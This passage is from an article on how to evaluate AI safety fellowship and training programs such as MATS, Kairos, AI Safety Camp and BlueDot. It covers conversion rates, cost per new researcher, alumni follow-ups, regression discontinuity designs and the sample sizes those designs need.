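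A funder who accepts this does not need a precise estimate of impact. Suppose it would pay $400,000 to add one capable researcher to the field. At $40,800 per fellow, MATS would be worth funding if it converted about one fellow in ten, even if it accelerated no one. That conversion rate seems quite plausible. One in ten is also exactly the difference between the two columns of the invented example, which had the same ratings and placement rate. The grantmaker's argument is a good reason to try these programs, but after several years and tens of millions of dollars, funders could reasonably ask for evidence that they convert that many fellows.

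Kairos has announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving over two years, the largest recent grant. In the same announcement, Kairos says it identified around 80 people in a "shallow retrospective" who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after its programs. An AI agent searched for past participants who now worked in the field, and staff checked each one by hand. Kairos calls the count conservative, and it includes only jobs at employers committed to AI safety, which is stricter than many programs' definitions.

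Thomas-Walters wrote that Kairos raised the money on the basis of this retrospective. Kairos does not say so, and Coefficient Giving may well have investigated for itself, but the public evidence is weak for such a large sum. At $400,000 per person, $50 million would have to add 125 people to the field. That is more than one and a half times the 80 that Kairos found, and some of those 80 would have entered anyway. This comparison is a little unfair to Kairos, since part of the money will go toward starting new organizations.

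Kairos believes that its programs were the main cause of a large fraction of these careers. It points out that it reaches people early, that many of them hadn't taken part in any other organization's AI safety programs, and that it surveys participants before and after. The first two are good reasons to expect more conversion than at MATS, whose applicants are usually further along. But someone who joined only Kairos's programs might have joined another organization's if Kairos hadn't existed, and before-and-after surveys can't separate the programs' effect from that of growing public interest in AI risk. Applications to SPAR, Kairos's research training program, rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, which means many people were becoming more interested before they had taken part in any program.

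Coefficient Giving may not be entirely satisfied with what programs send it. In a retrospective on its funding for careers work, which Thomas-Walters quotes, it reported "a wide range of how applicants monitor their outcomes" and said it was considering a project to set clearer standards. It is better placed to set them than anyone else, because programs that depend on its grants will probably collect whatever data it requires.

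### Responses to the audit

ML4Good gave the most concrete response. The audit prompted it to publish its impact assessment, in which it had tried to estimate outcomes for alumni who did not answer its survey. It had also chosen its outcome measures before sending the survey, though not before the cohorts began. For its next cohort, it now aims to include a comparison group or follow up with rejected applicants.

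Kidd said that MATS was updating its impact analysis and asked what data people would find useful, but did not promise a comparison group. BlueDot Impact does not appear to have replied, although one commenter found it hard to believe that such a prominent program had published so little evidence for its claim about impactful roles.

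## What alumni follow-ups show and what a comparison group would add

Without comparison groups, the best public evidence on conversion comes from evaluators who looked up what alumni did next. This method avoids much of the nonresponse bias in surveys, but the evaluators still had to judge which careers the program had changed.

### An outside assessment of AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp commissioned the most detailed follow-up from a research firm, Arb Research. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) tried to estimate how many participants had become AI safety researchers but would not have done so without the camp. The firm's directors, including Yagudin, had attended the camp. Holton investigated independently, but the directors and the camp's organizers commented on the report before it came out.

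Arb Research surveyed participants from every camp, and 24 of the 249 (about a tenth) answered. Four of the 24 (17%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. If the camp was pivotal for none of the people who didn't answer, the true share was 4 of 249, or 1.6%. That assumption is harsh, but 24 answers are too few to rule it out. One of the four was a cofounder of Arb Research, as the firm discloses, and leaving out that answer would lower the 17% to 13%.

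In the same survey, 17 of the 24 (71%) worked in AI safety or had a side project in it, which could have been reported as an impressive placement rate.

Because the response rate was low, Arb Research also looked up 101 participants in the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. All three camps had taken place online, and enough time had passed since then for careers to develop. Of these participants, 21 had no publications on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one afterwards, not counting their camp project or anything that grew out of it. After excluding people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, the evaluators counted 8 people (7.9% of the 101) who had "plausibly" changed direction after the camp.

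This second step is a judgment, and it could undercount or overcount the people the camp influenced. The filter would exclude an experienced machine learning researcher who turned to safety because of the camp, and counting publications misses people who took jobs where they don't publish. But a student who signs up for an AI safety camp is at a stage when many future researchers are about to publish for the first time, with or without a camp. Arb Research acknowledges that people who seem to have changed course because of the camp might have done so without it.

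The assessment lacks the number of similar people who started publishing without attending. Suppose that, of 101 similar people who did not attend, 13 had a first publication over the same years. The camp would then have added about 8 researchers, as the assessment estimates. If 21 of them had one, the camp would have added none, but the 8 people's careers would look the same to an evaluator who studied only participants.

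Arb Research estimated the cost per new researcher by assuming that the camp would have 100 participants a year and turn 5% to 10% of them into researchers, a range in which it had 70% confidence. The organizers had proposed spending between $60,000 and $300,000 a year. The cheapest combination is $60,000 for ten new researchers, or $6,000 each, and the most expensive is $300,000 for five, or $60,000 each. The middle two rows of the table give the firm's own estimates, and the other two apply the same arithmetic to its lowest and highest counts.

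| Share of participants converted | Cost per new researcher at $60,000 a year | Cost per new researcher at $300,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% (4 of 249) | $37,000 | $187,000 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 20.8% (21 of 101) | $2,900 | $14,400 |

Chance adds uncertainty even if the evaluators judged every case correctly, because 8 people out of 101 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 15%.

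Arb Research compares these costs with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which cost about $53,000 a year for each person training for AI safety work. The camp is cheaper on most of the firm's estimates, even if every grant produces a new researcher. The comparison is loose, as the firm says, because the camp usually reaches people earlier, and somebody still has to pay for the rest of their training. The assessment somewhat changed the mind of its lead author, Holton, who had expected virtually all participants to be on their way into the field already and was surprised by how many seemed to owe their position to the camp.

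### The 2022 alignment course

When BlueDot followed up its 2022 course, it had a baseline for comparison because its application form had asked about people's experience in AI safety and their career plans. From the answers, it estimated that 18 of the 342 people it offered places to were already working on AI safety. By early 2024, it counted 123 (36%) working on it roughly full-time, an increase of 105.

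BlueDot searched for all 342 people online and also sent them a survey, so someone who ignored the survey could still count toward the 123. However, it doesn't give a response rate or explain how it judged the course's influence on people who never answered.

Of the 105 additional people, 20 had shown no interest in an AI safety career when they applied. They either planned to do something else or had no career plans. BlueDot compared their plans with what they had done since and with their survey answers, and concluded that most of the 20 would not be in the field without the course. But in its closing summary, BlueDot credits the course with all 20, while "most" could mean as few as 11. At about £440 a student, the course cost around £150,000, so the cost per person who entered the field because of it was about £7,500 if there were 20 and £13,700 if there were 11.

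Plans that people wrote down in advance are better evidence than their later memories of those plans, but they show only what people intended in early 2022. ChatGPT came out that November, and some people who hadn't planned to work on AI would have decided to even without the course, especially if they were already curious enough to apply.

BlueDot counts the other 85 people, who had already wanted to work in AI safety, as accelerated. It cites their survey answers about how the course helped them find roles sooner and do better in them, but it does not estimate how much time they saved.

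Another 108 people applied for the course and got no offer. BlueDot had asked all applicants for a CV or LinkedIn profile, so it could have looked these people up in the same way. If a quarter of them had also moved into AI safety by 2024, the course probably made much less difference than the figure of 105 suggests. If almost none had, BlueDot's claims would be more credible, although the people it turned down were presumably weaker candidates on average.

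### Alumni of several programs

Outsiders can track alumni too. Christopher Clay went through 647 profiles of people from nine fellowships, including MATS and Talos. *Where do AI safety fellows go* gives a preliminary estimate that 80% of alumni were working in AI safety, based partly on AI tools and partly on Clay's judgment. This may be too high because people who leave the field have less reason to list a fellowship on LinkedIn. The 2026 audit dates this work to January 2024, but it must be later. Clay thought the profiles covered at most half of all alumni, so the 218 MATS profiles imply more than 430 MATS fellows, far more than MATS had trained by January 2024.

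The dataset is more useful for showing how programs overlap. More than a fifth of the people in *Where do AI safety fellows go* had done at least one other fellowship, and nine had gone directly between AI Safety Camp and MATS. Several programs can therefore take credit for the same career. For example, Marius Hobbhahn credits MATS with the existence of Apollo Research. The camp's organizers, quoted by Arb Research, list two founders and four jobs at Apollo among their alumni's outcomes. Apollo may have needed both programs, but a donor who adds up their claims will count it twice.

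### Comparing applicants on either side of the cutoff

The audit proposed replacing these judgments with a regression discontinuity, a method that estimates a program's effect by comparing people just above and just below an admission cutoff. Suppose a program admits everyone who scores at least 70 out of 100. An applicant who scored 71 is probably no better than one who scored 69, but only the first gets in. If people just above the cutoff enter the field much more often than people just below it, the program is the likely reason. The assumption that these applicants are alike seems reasonable here, because applications to MATS only weakly predict mentors' ratings.

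An evaluator would start with the scores from a past round and choose the outcome to measure before looking up any applicants. The audit suggests using full-time work in AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a second measure. Eighteen months is barely long enough for MATS, because a fellow who takes the full extension is still in the program 15 months after starting.

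The evaluator would then preregister the study, which means publishing a dated definition of success and analysis plan before seeing any results. Otherwise, the evaluator might be tempted to try several definitions of "working in AI safety" and report the most flattering one. As one commenter on the audit warned, preregistration cannot stop a program from analyzing its data privately first and cooperating only if it likes the results.

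Studying applicants' careers also raises a problem of consent, because they supplied their details only to get a place. The audit recommends either asking them for consent or documenting a legitimate interest in using the data, and removing names before the analysis in both cases. Asking for consent afterward would bring back some nonresponse bias, which programs could avoid in future rounds by adding a consent checkbox to the application form.

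Next, someone who doesn't know which applicants got in would decide whether each person's job counts as AI safety. This blind coding matters because many jobs are borderline and a coder may be more generous to a former fellow. Public profiles often mention the fellowship, so one person would have to copy out the employers and job titles for another to classify.

Finally, the evaluator would plot the outcome against the application score and fit a separate line on each side of the cutoff. Both lines will probably slope upward, because stronger applicants are more likely to enter the field even without the program. The estimated effect is the jump between the lines at the cutoff. For example, if the lower line reaches 62% at a score of 70 and the upper line starts at 74%, the program raised the chance of entering the field by an estimated 12 percentage points. In the same example, 80% of all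 admitted applicants and 40% of all rejected ones might have entered the field, but much of that 40-point gap would be a selection effect.

Defenders of the programs pointed out that the 12 points would apply only to people near the cutoff. That figure would still help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60.

### A precedent from research grants

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, applied this method to a Dutch grant of €250,000 for researchers who had recently finished a PhD. The funder used a strict cutoff, so every winner had scored higher than every loser. Bol and colleagues compared the two lowest-ranked winners with the two highest-ranked losers. MATS mentors choose their own fellows, so an evaluator could perhaps treat each mentor's ranking as a small competition of this kind.

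Of the narrow winners, 26% later won a midcareer grant, compared with 10% of the narrow losers. Winning also raised the chance of being a full professor 10 to 16 years later from 19% to 28%. Bol and colleagues found no jump at the cutoff in publications or citations before the competition, which suggests that the two groups were alike. They found no jump afterwards either, so the grant seems to have advanced careers without measurably increasing scientific output.

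If the funder had surveyed the winners, the winners could truthfully have said that the grant helped their careers, and many might have said that it improved their research too. A fellowship could likewise help alumni get hired mainly because employers recognize its name. That would look like success in a study that measured only employment, so studies should also measure the quality of alumni's work.

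Part of the gap arose because losing discouraged people from applying again. In the study by Bol and colleagues, only 40% of the narrow losers ever applied for the midcareer grant, compared with 59% of the narrow winners. This is a problem for the method, because a rejection can discourage people in a way that the program's absence would not. If a rejection from MATS discourages someone from working on AI safety, the comparison would count that harm as a benefit of MATS.

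The Dutch effect may also be unusually large. The Research on Research Institute's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* covers more than 100,000 applications to 14 funding programs in four countries. The Matthew effect is the tendency of early success to bring more success. In the combined data, 26% of early winners got later funding, compared with 15% of losers. Among applicants near the cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%, although this comparison is less reliable than the Dutch one because most of these funders had no strict cutoff. An evaluator who compared all winners with all losers would have found a gap of 11 percentage points instead of 2, and an AI safety program that compared its fellows with everyone it rejected could exaggerate its effect in the same way.

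### How many applicants a study needs

Most AI safety programs are too small to run such a study alone. Suppose that 80% of the people just above a cutoff enter the field, and that an evaluator wants to be able to distinguish this from a lower rate just below it. For a simple comparison of two groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

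where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 7.85 reflects two conventional choices, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. If the lower rate is 60%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.40 ÷ 0.04, or about 80 people in each group. If it is 70%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.37 ÷ 0.01, or about 290.

In a smaller study, 24 of 30 participants and 21 of 30 people in the comparison group might enter the field. The observed difference would be 10 percentage points, but the plausible range would run from 12 points worse to 32 points better. Because the result would not be statistically significant, some readers would wrongly conclude that the program doesn't work.

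A regression discontinuity needs more people than a simple comparison because it also has to estimate how the outcome changes with the score. The evaluator fits a line on each side of the cutoff and compares the heights of the two lines at the cutoff, where each line ends and is less certain than in its middle. If applicants' scores are evenly spaced on both sides, the study needs about four times as many people, or roughly 320 in each group to detect a difference between 80% and 60%, and 1,160 to detect one between 80% and 70%.

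MATS admits about 360 fellows a year. If it included all of them, not just those near the cutoff, it could reach the first number in a year and the second in a little over three. LASR Labs takes at most 16 people at a time and would need 20 cohorts to reach even the first. The audit therefore recommends pooling applicants from many programs or, if that isn't possible, comparing fellows with near-miss applicants and accepting that the fellows may have been slightly better to begin with.

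Rejected applicants who join other programs make the effect even harder to detect. Suppose that 60% of near-miss applicants would enter the field without any fellowship and 80% would with one. If half of them get into an equally good fellowship elsewhere, 70% of the near-miss group will enter the field, and the measured effect will be 10 points instead of 20. The evaluator will then need 290 people in each group instead of 80, even for the simple comparison.

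The 10-point estimate is right for a donor deciding whether to fund one more program, because the other fellowships will exist anyway. A funder asking what fellowships achieve altogether needs the full effect, which is twice as large. A pooled study could help, since its records would show which rejected applicants had been admitted elsewhere in the pool. But it would estimate an average across programs, so a program that did nothing for its fellows could go unnoticed.
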